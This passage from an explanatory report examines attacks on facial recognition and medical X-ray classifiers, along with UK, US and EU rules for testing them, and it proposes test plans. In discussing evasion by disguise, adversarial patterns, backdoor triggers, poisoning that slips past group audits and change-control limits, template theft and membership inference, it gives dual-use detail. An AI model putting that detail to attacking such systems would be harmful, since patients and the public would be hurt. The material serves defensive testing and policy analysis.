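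A system is more likely to meet this criterion in a smaller trial, because a difference must be larger to be statistically significant when fewer people take part. NPL's data do not show whether Black women really are harder for the software to recognise.

False matches matter more to innocent passers-by, since an officer may stop them. At the loosest threshold, 0.56, 22 of the 33 people with a false match were Black, although Black recruits made 29 per cent of the walks. Mansfield found this difference statistically significant and recommended a threshold of at least 0.60. He later told MPs that he did not believe the police used the low thresholds at which the bias appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

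At the 0.60 setting with looser face detection, four Asian and three Black recruits had false matches, and no White recruits did. White recruits made 45 per cent of the walks. If everyone had been equally prone to false matches, a group of seven would have included no White people about 1.5 per cent of the time. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, and seven people are too few to prove a bias, but the result is also poor evidence that the software treats the groups equally.

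Crowding had a clearer effect on misses. On the busiest day, the software recognised recruits under 170 centimetres tall on 77 per cent of walks and taller ones on 91 per cent.

The police and their critics interpret these results differently. The police emphasise in Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* that some settings show no statistically significant difference between groups. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, responded that the trial confirmed race and sex biases and left it to the police to choose settings that reduce them. It also rejects live face recognition as mass surveillance without suspicion, an objection that accuracy tests cannot resolve. The Minderoo Centre at Cambridge welcomed the independent testing but said that more work was needed on fairness, transparency and accountability.

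### Volunteers who wanted to be recognised

NPL's trial included nobody trying to avoid recognition. The organisers told recruits to walk normally through the zone of recognition and not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera. Mansfield notes in a footnote that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces, intentionally or by accident, but he chose to measure accuracy on faces the system processed. Recruits could wear sunglasses and sunhats, as many passers-by did, but he did not test the system on people in face masks.

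The trial also compared people with photographs taken within a day or two of the video. Many custody pictures are old, and Mansfield expects recognition to be worse with old photographs. Compression of the recorded video, however, may have lowered the measured accuracy. The 89 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for willing people with recent photographs, but probably too high for a wanted person who hides their face.

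Three later tests reused the images of these volunteers collected in 2022. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database, and another report by the National Physical Laboratory (2025) covered Idemia software for a new national service. Both programs mainly search stored pictures after an event. In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested a live system, Corsight's Apollo 4. Using the same images makes it easier to compare suppliers, but the images include no one in a deliberate disguise. The police could have good reasons to keep results from tests with disguises secret, because they would show which disguises work, but a force that buys the software needs to know them.

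NPL's recruits included a pair of identical twins. It enrolled both, and the live software always told them apart, but NPL did not test the software with only one twin on the watchlist. In the still-photograph tests, the twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, well above the live threshold of 0.60, so the other twin would probably have set off a false alert. Fraternal twins scored no higher against each other than strangers do. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's software matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist, which led to a lawsuit. According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, officers stopped Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

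### What NIST measures

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation compares software from many developers on the same large collections of photographs. One part tests one-to-one comparisons, as at a passport gate, and another tests searches of databases that may contain millions of people. NIST reports how often the software misses a person who is in the database and how often it returns a match for someone who is not. NPL measured the same kinds of error, but most of NIST's pictures are stills, such as visa and custody photographs, in which people usually face the camera.

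NIST also tested recognition in video in its *Face in Video Evaluation* (2017), which covered "non-cooperative" people. Here the term means that they paid no attention to the camera, as when someone looks at a shop window. It does not mean that they changed their appearance to defeat the software.

A separate NIST evaluation in 2023 tested 82 programs designed to detect presentation attacks in ordinary colour pictures and video. It used nine kinds of attack, some meant to impersonate another person and others to conceal the wearer's identity. No program could detect every kind. This evaluation is more relevant to disguises, but it measures only whether a program detects the attack. Police also need to know whether their system still recognises the person wearing the disguise.

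### Error rates for each kind of attack

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing the detection of presentation attacks. It calls the object used in an attack a presentation attack instrument, and it groups instruments made in the same way into species. Printed photographs might form one species and silicone masks another. For each species, testers calculate

attack error rate = attacks classified as genuine / all attacks with that species

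and, separately,

genuine error rate = genuine presentations classified as attacks / all genuine presentations

The standard requires a separate error rate for each species of attack, such as printed photographs or silicone masks, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system accepts nine of 900 printed photographs and 40 of 100 silicone masks. Its average error rate is 4.9 per cent, but it accepts the masks 40 per cent of the time. Testing more photographs would lower the average without making the system safer.

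These results apply only to the types of attack instrument tested. The standard sets no pass mark, so a buyer or certification scheme has to decide what error rate is acceptable. It covers people who conceal their identity as well as impostors, and it includes measures for complete systems. A police force could therefore use it to test disguises, but would have to choose suitable ones, such as scarves and patterned snoods.

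### Why tests for phones and gates fit crowds poorly

A traveller at a passport gate stands still, faces the camera and wants the system to recognise her. If it doesn't, the gate stays closed and she can try again or go to an officer. The main attacker here is an impostor. A system that rejects anything suspicious usually stops him, but also delays some honest travellers.

If a street surveillance system rejects a wanted man's masked face as a possible attack and does not compare it with the watchlist, his disguise has worked. The system could instead alert an officer to every suspected disguise, but if it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 100,000 passers-by, officers would have 1,000 extra alerts to check. Scarves and hats in winter could raise that number. Officers would also need a lawful reason to stop people simply for covering their faces.

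Attempts are also harder to count on the street. A phone or gate registers each attempt to use it, but a street system registers nothing if a man walks past with his head lowered and the software doesn't find his face. Without an independent record of who walked past, which NPL's barcodes provided for its volunteers, a street test can count only the faces the software found, and it leaves out the people who evaded it most completely.

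### The 2026 court ruling and proposed law

On 21 April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge by Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, to the lawfulness of the Metropolitan Police's policy on overt use of live face recognition (High Court, *Press Summary*, 2026). The claimants thought the policy gave officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the technology (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*). The judges found that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that because the challenge was framed narrowly, it left significant questions unanswered. The ruling does not establish that the software is accurate or hard to deceive.

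In November 2026, the government proposed a specific law on police face recognition. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises independent testing for bias by age, gender or race, a legal code of practice, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the new oversight body will combine and expand the functions of existing ones.

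William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether a particular application works and how national technical standards would emerge. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also reports that practice differed between the forces he observed. The government had not yet put before Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. Big Brother Watch called the proposals totally inadequate, arguing that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when a force breaches them, and demanded that expansion stop until safeguards are in place.

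### Missing tests for poisoning and template theft

Mansfield's report does not test for poisoned training data or for what an attacker could learn from stolen templates. The stated purpose of the later NPL reports is also to measure accuracy and equitability. The Home Office's November announcement requires tests for bias but not for attacks. Police forces may examine some of these risks in unpublished contracts or security reviews, but buyers have no public figures for the risk from either poisoned training data or stolen templates.

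A good score in NPL's trial does not rule out a backdoor, because participants would have worn the trigger that activates it only by chance. NIST's evaluations cannot rule one out either, because developers submit finished software without the photographs used to train it. Accuracy tests also don't measure how easily a thief could reconstruct a face from its template.

The police explain their choice of tests mainly in terms of fairness. They argue in Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* that responsible use requires knowing how accurate the software is and how well it works for different groups. British public bodies also have a legal duty to consider equality. Police chiefs updated their assessments under that duty after NPL tested the Cognitec software and found some bias, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability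 evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

The police also argue that trained people make the final decision, and the Home Office gives the same assurance about the new system that searches stored pictures. But in January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury after such a search wrongly linked him to a burglary, and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the pictures themselves before the arrest. Big Brother Watch reports that the police inspectorate later found some officers treating the software's scores as entirely accurate. NPL left human checks out of its 2022 trial, so its results don't measure how often officers would catch the software's mistakes.

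Critics mostly defend innocent people against false matches and surveillance, so they have little reason to ask for software that can recognise people in disguise. Template theft should concern them more, since it could expose the people they want to protect. They may soon be able to raise it with Parliament's Home Affairs Committee. Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry* reports that the committee is asking what safeguards police technology needs for data security and resilience, with evidence due by 3 February 2027. The government also plans to buy live face recognition centrally, which would let it set the same security tests for every supplier.

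## How medical image classifiers are reviewed before use

A company that wants to sell a diagnostic image classifier in the United States normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. Under the most common route, called 510(k), the company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through a De Novo request, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, the fullest review. British police forces, by contrast, largely decide for themselves what to test before they use face recognition.

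The older device in a 510(k) comparison need not contain any AI. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device without AI has no training data to poison, so it may offer no benchmark for resisting such an attack. A reviewer could treat poisoning as a different question of safety, but the comparison does not require reviewers to consider it.

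### What the law requires

The binding security rules are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They have applied since 29 March 2023 to applications for "cyber devices". According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), these are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have technical features that could be vulnerable to attack. A chest X-ray classifier that downloads its updates would normally qualify.

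The manufacturer of a cyber device has three main duties. First, it must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. Second, it must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and it must supply updates and patches. Failing to meet this second duty is a prohibited act under federal law. Third, it must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components, including open-source ones. Blue Goat Cyber, a vendor of security services, warns that an application without the required information can be put on hold before the substantive review begins.

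Section 524B does not mention poisoned training data, altered images or membership inference. Its "reasonable assurance" standard is broad enough to cover all three, but it leaves the manufacturer and the FDA to decide what evidence is enough. The bill of materials should list any outdated program the product uses to open image files, which is useful because attackers exploit such programs. But the bill covers only software, so it need not identify the hospitals that supplied the training X-rays or the people who labelled them.

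The duties cover applications for authorisation, so a classifier authorised before March 2023, such as the eye-disease program that the FDA allowed onto the market in 2018, did not have to meet them at the time.

### What the FDA recommends

The cybersecurity guidance explains how manufacturers can meet these duties. The FDA issued the current edition in final form in February 2026, replacing one from June 2025. Even in final form, the guidance is not binding. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means "suggested or recommended, but not required", unless the guidance is citing a law or regulation. Manufacturers may use another method if it satisfies the law.

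The FDA recommends that manufacturers build a threat model, assess the risks and test their security controls, with more documentation for devices at greater risk. It also advises them to plan for the least secure network on which they expect the device to run. This advice is relevant to the hospital where Mirsky and colleagues intercepted an unencrypted CT scan. A manufacturer following it would not assume that every scan reaching its classifier was genuine.

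The guidance lists authenticity, which includes data integrity, among its security objectives, and applies these objectives to devices containing AI. Digital signatures on scans would serve that objective well, but a signed scan can still go to a classifier trained on false labels. The general guidance covers that problem only if interpreted broadly.

### The unfinished guidance on AI

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices on 7 January 2025. Every page is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and the FDA's web page describes the recommendations as non-binding. In its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency put the final version on its B-list, for documents it would publish if resources permitted.

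Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finishing the guidance had become one of the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI, which could matter for models that answer doctors' questions about a scan. Until the AI guidance is final, a manufacturer can treat the draft only as a good indication of what reviewers may ask.

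The FDA's draft is much more specific about attacks than the law is. The FDA names data poisoning, model evasion, data leakage, and the inversion or theft of models, and describes attackers who plant backdoors to trigger biased behaviour. The table pairs the FDA's suggested safeguards with the attacks covered in earlier sections.

| Threat | Safeguards the FDA suggests | What could still get through |
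|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Checking and cleaning data, anomaly detection, cryptographic hashes, adversarial training | False labels that an insider enters before anyone computes the hash |
| Model evasion | Adversarial training, strict checks on inputs | A realistic tumour added to a scan |
| Data leakage | Access controls, encryption, removal of identifying details | Membership inference from the finished classifier's answers |

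Adversarial training is an odd choice against poisoning, because it teaches the network to keep giving the labelled answer when an image is altered. If an insider has labelled an image showing pneumonia "healthy", the training could reinforce the false label. Adversarial training may weaken some kinds of poisoning, but manufacturers would have to show that it works against the kind they are concerned about.

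The safeguards against leakage protect the stored images, but membership inference doesn't require access to them. An attacker who already has a patient's X-ray can submit it to the classifier and use the classifier's confidence to infer whether the image was in the training data. Removing patients' names from the stored images doesn't prevent this. The cybersecurity section of the draft does not name membership inference. It suggests differential privacy, which limits what such an attack can reveal, but lists it among the defences against forged data. It asks manufacturers to explain any loss of accuracy, but does not propose a value for ε or specify whether the guarantee should cover each image or each patient.

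### Two tests that can miss an attack on the model

The draft recommends that manufacturers explain why their security testing suits the risks to the model, and that they do at least malformed input (fuzz) testing and penetration testing.

A fuzz test feeds the software damaged or nonsensical files, such as an X-ray whose stated width is negative, and checks whether the software crashes or behaves dangerously. An X-ray in which every pixel has changed by at most 2/255 is still a valid file. The classifier opens it normally and returns a wrong answer with high confidence, so the software passes a test that checks for crashes.

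In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into the system. They might find an exposed password or a way to replace the model file. They could also try to fool the classifier with altered images or identify patients in its training data, but only if asked. A manufacturer could therefore run both recommended tests without measuring how its classifier performs under any of the attacks described in the same section. A reviewer might object, since under the draft manufacturers should also explain why their tests are appropriate, but the stated minimum would not resolve the disagreement.

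Outside its security section, the draft recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site, scanner and other subgroups. These results could expose some poisoning, such as poisoning that causes errors on young patients. However, the FDA does not expect each subgroup to be large enough for a statistically reliable result unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

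Suppose the test set includes 20 young patients with pneumonia, and poisoning has doubled the classifier's miss rate for them from 10 to 20 per cent. The expected number of misses rises from two to four. An unpoisoned classifier would miss four or more of them about 13 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who saw four misses would have little reason to suspect poisoning.

### What public summaries can show

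The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind most of its marketing decisions. These summaries are the obvious place to check whether anyone tested a classifier with altered images or tried to identify the patients in its training data. The draft would add information about AI to the summaries, but not about attacks.

It recommends that manufacturers state that the device uses AI and explain how, name the type of model and its limitations, and describe how they will update it. They should also report the size, source and demographic make-up of the training and validation data, explain how they kept test data independent, and describe the statistical confidence of the predictions. The list does not include security tests, so even if a manufacturer followed it fully, a hospital could be unable to tell whether anyone had tested the classifier against attacks before sale.

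If a summary doesn't mention such tests, that is weak evidence that nobody ran them, because the complete application goes to the FDA privately and manufacturers leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public version. Some details of a successful attack are also better kept private. But a summary could report that testers tried to identify patients in the training data, how they measured success and what they found, without explaining how to repeat the attack.

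Hospitals also need to know what the accuracy figures in these summaries measure. An AUC measured on independent, untampered X-rays is evidence about ordinary diagnosis, but it doesn't measure a classifier's resistance to altered images. The backdoor experiments showed that it can be slightly higher for a poisoned model than for a clean one.

The recommended description of the training data can also help attackers. If it names the hospital and the kind of patients whose images the developer used, someone planning a membership attack knows where to look for similar images to train reference models. For a classifier trained on general chest X-rays, that risk is reasonable because the description lets doctors judge whether the data resemble their own patients. The choice is harder for a classifier trained only on images from an HIV clinic, because learning that someone's image was in the training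 data would suggest that the person has HIV.

### Retrained models and change-control plans

A classifier that passes review may later be retrained on new images, and those images may be poisoned. The law lets a manufacturer seek advance permission for such updates through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final, unlike its general guidance on AI devices, but both consist of recommendations.

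The arrangement benefits patients because the manufacturer can correct a classifier sooner if it performs badly on images from a new scanner. However, the tests written into the plan have to catch problems that a new review might otherwise have caught.

Suppose a plan allows the release of any version that misses no more than 12 per cent of pneumonias overall. The current version misses 10 per cent in every group. Someone then poisons the new training data so that the next version misses 50 per cent of pneumonias in a group that makes up one-twentieth of the patients with the disease. The overall rate becomes

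0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 12%

and the update passes. A limit for each group would catch it, if the test set contained enough patients from that group.

If a plan lets each version's miss rate be up to one percentage point higher than the previous version's, five updates could add five points even though each passed its own test. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed prevents this. It also makes it harder for an insider to degrade the classifier gradually by adding a few poisoned images before each update.

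Privacy test results for one version of a classifier don't apply to the next. Retraining may add patients who were not in the earlier data, and Askari and Golnari found that longer training can increase leakage without improving diagnosis. A test of the first version therefore provides no assurance for a patient whose scan the developer added to the third. If the authorised plan contains only accuracy tests, nobody has to repeat a privacy test or an attack with altered images before the third version reaches hospitals.

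Monitoring after release could catch some of these faults. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but someone has to recognise a missed pneumonia as the software's error before anyone can report it. The FDA notes that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when the process is highly automated. According to the draft, the agency generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan in a 510(k) application, except for certain types of device. It can make such a plan a condition of premarket approval, or require one for a new type of device that comes through the De Novo route.

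### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its fifth paragraph lists the weaknesses specific to AI: data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. Providers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these.

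Recital 76, part of the Act's introductory text, gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model, though Article 15 does not name it. Recitals create no duties of their own, but they help courts and regulators interpret the law, so reading "confidentiality attacks" in Article 15 to include membership inference is well supported.

It is less certain that Article 15 covers insiders. It requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. A radiographer who mislabels X-rays as part of her job is authorised to handle them and may not be a third party. The later sentence on data poisoning does not repeat this restriction, so the better reading is that providers have to consider her too. A narrow reading would exclude the type of attacker that Abtahi and colleagues consider the most feasible.

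The type of system determines whether and when these duties apply. The Act classifies remote biometric identification as high-risk under Annex III, its list of sensitive uses. Medical devices are high-risk under Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws, if device law requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for most diagnostic software. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the duties for the two groups by different amounts.

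| System | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in crowds | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even before the biometric date, a separate part of the Act bans most live face recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions. The Act doesn't apply to police in London, because the United Kingdom is outside the EU.

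The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. In August 2028, Article 15 will add the explicit list of attacks on models. It generally will not apply to a classifier sold before then unless the classifier's design changes significantly afterwards, so older products could stay in hospitals for years without meeting it.

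The EU has its own version of the change-control plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. Choosing the tests for each update therefore requires the same care.

### Is adversarial testing rarely mandatory?

Abtahi and colleagues criticize clinical validation and regulation for rarely requiring tests of adversarial robustness. US law and guidance support this criticism. Section 524B requires assurance of security but doesn't name such a test. The final cybersecurity guidance is not binding. The draft AI guidance is not binding either, and a manufacturer can meet the minimum it suggests without running attacks on its model.

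In the EU, the complaint is accurate now but will become harder to defend. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Together with Article 15, this requirement makes it difficult for a provider to claim that its classifier resists altered images without having tested it on any.

Even so, neither article prescribes a particular attack to test against or a maximum success rate for attacks. The same Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to conduct and document "adversarial testing", but legislators did not include those words in the rules for diagnostic software. Technical standards may add these details. Until they do, two manufacturers could both claim to meet Article 15 even if one tested against far more skilled attackers than the other.

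There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, but not for letting manufacturers leave out the test altogether. A law that fixed one attack and one value of ε would soon be out of date, and manufacturers would tune their defences to it. A classifier used only to sort a radiologist's queue may also need different tests from one that diagnoses without a doctor. A regulator can still require an adaptive attack without specifying how to carry it out.

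### Does privacy law hide poisoning?

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to find. They believe the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may restrict comparisons between patients, searches for anomalies and audits across several institutions. They call this a paradox, because the rules that protect patients could also protect someone who harms them. The strength of their claim varies. They write in one place that privacy rules "may" complicate detection, and in another that the rules delay it substantially.

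HIPAA's wording gives little support to the claim for a single hospital. A hospital may use its own patients' records for quality assessment and improvement, which would naturally include checking whether a classifier misses pneumonia in one group of patients. HIPAA's security rules require the hospital to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. It may also give patient information to the manufacturer of an FDA-regulated product for work on that product's safety or effectiveness. It usually has to share only the minimum necessary, but that can include the X-rays the classifier got wrong.

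Sharing between hospitals is harder. One hospital can generally pass identifiable records to another for quality work only if both have treated the patient. For other patients, they can sign a written agreement to exchange a "limited data set", which leaves out names and most other direct identifiers but can keep dates. Negotiating these agreements takes time, and a hospital's lawyers may consider even lawful sharing too risky. This makes an investigation across 50 institutions difficult, but the law does not forbid it.

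The GDPR is stricter about the use of health data but has exceptions for managing health care and for ensuring the quality and safety of medical devices. These exceptions depend on EU or national law, so a group of hospitals in several countries may need more than one legal analysis. The regulation also helps the investigators, because it requires organisations to protect the integrity of personal data and, where appropriate, to test their security measures regularly.

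Under the GDPR, organisations may keep identifiable data only as long as they need it. This could make poisoned training data harder to detect, and better paperwork would not solve the problem. If a developer deletes the training images once the classifier is finished, nobody can later search them for a trigger or false labels. The developer can argue that it needs to keep the images to investigate safety problems, but it then has to protect a large store of patients' images for years.

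Privacy technology can create a similar conflict even when no law requires it. For example, secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing which hospital's update is unusual. The FDA's draft suggests defending against forged data with a related technique, secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties train a model without revealing their data to one another. This keeps the images confidential but does not by itself show that they are genuine.

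Many audits can avoid the conflict by sharing totals instead of records. In the earlier example, an audit needed 85 cases to have a good chance of detecting that the miss rate had doubled. A clinic that confirms two pneumonias a month in a particular group of patients would take about three and a half years to collect that many, while twenty such clinics together would take just over two months. Each clinic would need to report only how many pneumonias it had confirmed in that group and how many of those the classifier had missed. Very small totals can still identify a patient, so the clinics might combine several weeks of counts before reporting.

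## Threat models and tests that fit each setting

Neither the British police trials nor the FDA's suggested minimum tests measure how often someone could fool a classifier on purpose. A police force or hospital that wants to know this has to specify its own tests. It should begin by identifying the likely attacker, who differs greatly between the two settings.

| | Watchlist camera | Chest X-ray tool |
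|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone on the watchlist, or anyone who wants to stay anonymous | A clinician, a hospital or supplier insider, or a criminal on the network |
| Motive | To walk past without an alert | Payment, extortion, sabotage, or learning who was a patient |
| Access | His own appearance, and often the time and place of the deployment | Image files, training data or the tool's answers |
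| Number of attempts | One per walk, with no score; unlimited practice on open models | Often many, with a probability each time |
| Victim | The public after a miss; a stranger after a false match | Usually the patient; an insurer in billing fraud |
| Visible sign of failure | None after a miss; a wrong alert after a false match | A result that does not fit the image, or a disease that surfaces later |
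| Who would notice | Nobody after a miss; the officer or the person stopped after a false match | The radiologist, the patient's next doctor or an auditor |

A person trying to evade live facial recognition on the street controls little except what he wears, but he often knows when the cameras will be in use. According to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition technology guidance published*, police forces should announce deployments on their websites and social media unless a critical threat makes that impractical. A successful disguise triggers no alert, so a force cannot estimate its evasion rate from its logs and has to test with volunteers.

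In a hospital, the attacker and the patient are usually different people, and the patient wants the right answer. The attacker also needs access to the system. Insurers may have the strongest financial motive to manipulate medical AI, but Chang and colleagues expect them to need a partner because they have little access. A missed pneumonia can come to light when the patient returns. That is too late to prevent the delay, but if someone links the later diagnosis to the earlier X-ray, the hospital has evidence that the police never get.

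A police force should test simple disguises before sophisticated ones. Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 industry workers, recruited online, about attacks on face recognition. Of these, 78 per cent thought visible attacks were more harmful than nearly invisible ones, and 98 per cent thought they were easier to carry out. The survey measured opinions about systems such as door locks, not watchlists, but on a street, too, wearing a scarf is easier than using a nearly invisible attack.

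The research literature is a poor guide to priorities for hospitals. Evasion was the subject of 43.8 per cent of the security studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, but a hospital that retrains its own classifier probably has more to fear from an insider who changes labels than from one who adds calculated, invisible noise to images. Changing labels takes less skill and affects every later patient.

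### A test plan for a watchlist camera

In both plans, "evidence" means that experiments on similar models have demonstrated the attack and a way to measure it. "Judgement" means that the item rests on reasoning about how people use the system. No experiment has validated either plan as a whole.

| Attack | Test | Metric | Assumed access | Repeat after | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disguise | Enrolled volunteers walk past with and without scarves, goggles and hats | Share of walks without an alert, by disguise and group | Own appearance; time and place | New software, threshold or camera position | Evidence |
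| Computed pattern | The same walks, with patterns designed on open models and tuned on a copy of the product | The same, compared with a plain scarf | Open models; the product's answers | New software or a stronger published attack | Evidence that patterns transfer; judgement for streets |
| Impersonation | Disguised volunteers who are not enrolled walk past, and officers check the alerts | False alerts and mistaken stops per 10,000 walks; the person most often matched | A photograph of the target | New software, threshold or longer watchlist | Mixed |
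| Swapped enrolled photograph | A tester swaps pictures in a practice watchlist | Share of swaps staff find before deployment | Permission to edit the watchlist | New staff procedure or software | Judgement |
| Backdoor | Testers plant triggers in copies of the network and search these and clean copies | Triggers found; false alarms on clean copies | Attacker controls training; tester sees parameters | Every new network | Evidence for fixed-name networks; judgement for watchlists |
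| Template theft | Testers rebuild faces from copied templates | Share that match a different photograph of the same person | Stolen templates; use of the network | New network or template protection | Evidence |
| Training-data membership | The supplier compares people in the training data with similar outsiders | People identified at one false alarm in 1,000; highest individual scores | New photographs and their templates | Every retraining | Evidence |

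The first test can reuse the barcode method from the National Physical Laboratory's trial. Volunteers should also enrol with photographs that are several years old, like many custody pictures.

The number of volunteers limits what a good result can prove. If n people each walk past once in a scarf and the system recognises all of them, the highest evasion rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is

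1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 40 volunteers this is about 7 per cent. Sending the same 40 people past ten times each would not lower it to 0.7 per cent, because software that recognises a person once is likely to recognise them again.

The swapped-photograph test has the least research support and is among the cheapest to run. The College of Policing already expects forces to review watchlist images before every deployment, and planting a few swapped photographs would show whether that review catches them.

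### A test plan for a chest X-ray tool

| Attack | Test | Metric | Assumed access | Repeat after | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint changes | Testers alter stored X-rays to reverse the tool's answer | Correct answers reversed at the hospital's threshold; pneumonias the radiologist then misses | Parameters in one test; answers only in another | Retraining; new threshold or image processing | Evidence for the tool; judgement for its effect on readers |
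| Forged anatomy | Radiologists diagnose a normal caseload with a few forgeries mixed in | Wrong diagnoses; forgeries that signature checks stop | Ability to change files in the archive or in transit | New scanner, archive, viewer or signing software | Evidence |
| False labels for one group | Testers mislabel that group's pneumonias in a copy of the data, retrain, and run the usual audit | Smallest rise in missed pneumonias the audit detects | Permission to change labels | Every retraining | Evidence |
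| Backdoor | Testers plant triggers in copies of the tool and search these and clean copies | Triggers found; false alarms on clean copies | Training data and later images | Every retraining or new pretrained component | Mixed |
| Membership inference | Testers train many versions on random halves of the patients | Patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.95; the highest scores; the average | The patient's X-ray, its label and the tool's probabilities | Every retraining; any change in the answers returned | Evidence |
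| Leaks from federated updates | A tester at the server looks for known patients in each hospital's update | Patients identified at a low false alarm rate | Individual updates | New participants or aggregation method | Evidence from a few studies |

These tests must use copies of the tool and old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, so that no forgery can enter a real patient's record. Radiologists can agree in advance to take part without learning which cases are forged.

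The test for false labels measures the hospital's audit as well as its classifier. A team that plants a fault of known size can find out whether the audit would catch it, whereas an ordinary audit might find nothing because it included too few patients.

Testing with a single membership attack is not enough, because different attacks, and even different runs of the same attack, expose different people. Wang and colleagues combined several attacks and several runs of each, and identified five times as many training pictures as the best single attack did at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. They used everyday pictures, so the gain on X-rays could differ.

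Combining attacks can also inflate a result. If a tester runs five attacks, each with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, and counts a patient as exposed when any of them is positive, the combined rate could reach five in 1,000. The tester has to reset the threshold using patients known to be outside the training data.

### Rules for both plans

A test should include the people who act on the classifier's answer. The chance that an attack does harm is

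P(the software is wrong) × P(nobody corrects it, given that it is wrong)

Suppose a faint change makes the software miss pneumonia on 90 of 100 X-rays that show it, and the radiologist, reassured by the clear result, overlooks the disease in 30 per cent of those 90. The attack then leads to 27 missed pneumonias. In face recognition surveillance, no officer sees the picture of a wanted man whom the software misses, so none of these misses are corrected. Human review can therefore reduce wrongful stops but not evasion, and a police force should not cite it as a defence against disguises.

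Testing the whole product can also show that an attack works less often than it did in research. Cao and colleagues' coloured light was very effective against a research liveness detector but fooled two commercial ones only 10.6 and 3.2 per cent of the time. One reason is that the commercial products required a view of the area around the face, which exposed the edge of the printed portrait. However, the researchers used random colours on these products because they could not send enough queries to choose better ones, so a patient attacker might succeed more often.

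The attacks used in a test must adapt to the defence being tested. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against altered inputs that later researchers showed to be ineffective. Cao and colleagues' own defence shows how testing on a fixed set of pictures can make a defence look stronger than it is. After they retrained the liveness detector on coloured portraits, it misclassified only 19 per cent of a set of coloured pictures. When they ran the attack again on the retrained detector, it found new colours and succeeded 85 per cent of the time, though it needed many more queries.

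Testers therefore need time to design an attack for each defence, and they should show that they have implemented it correctly. They can run it on an undefended copy of the classifier, where it ought to succeed. They can also relax the limit on how much of the picture may change. With no limit, the tester can replace the whole picture, so an attack that still fails contains a mistake, and its earlier failures are not evidence that the defence works.

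Reports should give the results for the worst-affected people and the most effective disguise alongside the average, but choosing the worst of several results exaggerates the problem. Suppose ten disguises each hide 20 per cent of wearers, and a police force tests each on 40 people. The most successful disguise would probably appear to hide about 30 per cent by chance alone. The force should test that disguise again on new volunteers and publish the second figure. A hospital that finds an unusually high miss rate in one patient group should do the same with new cases.

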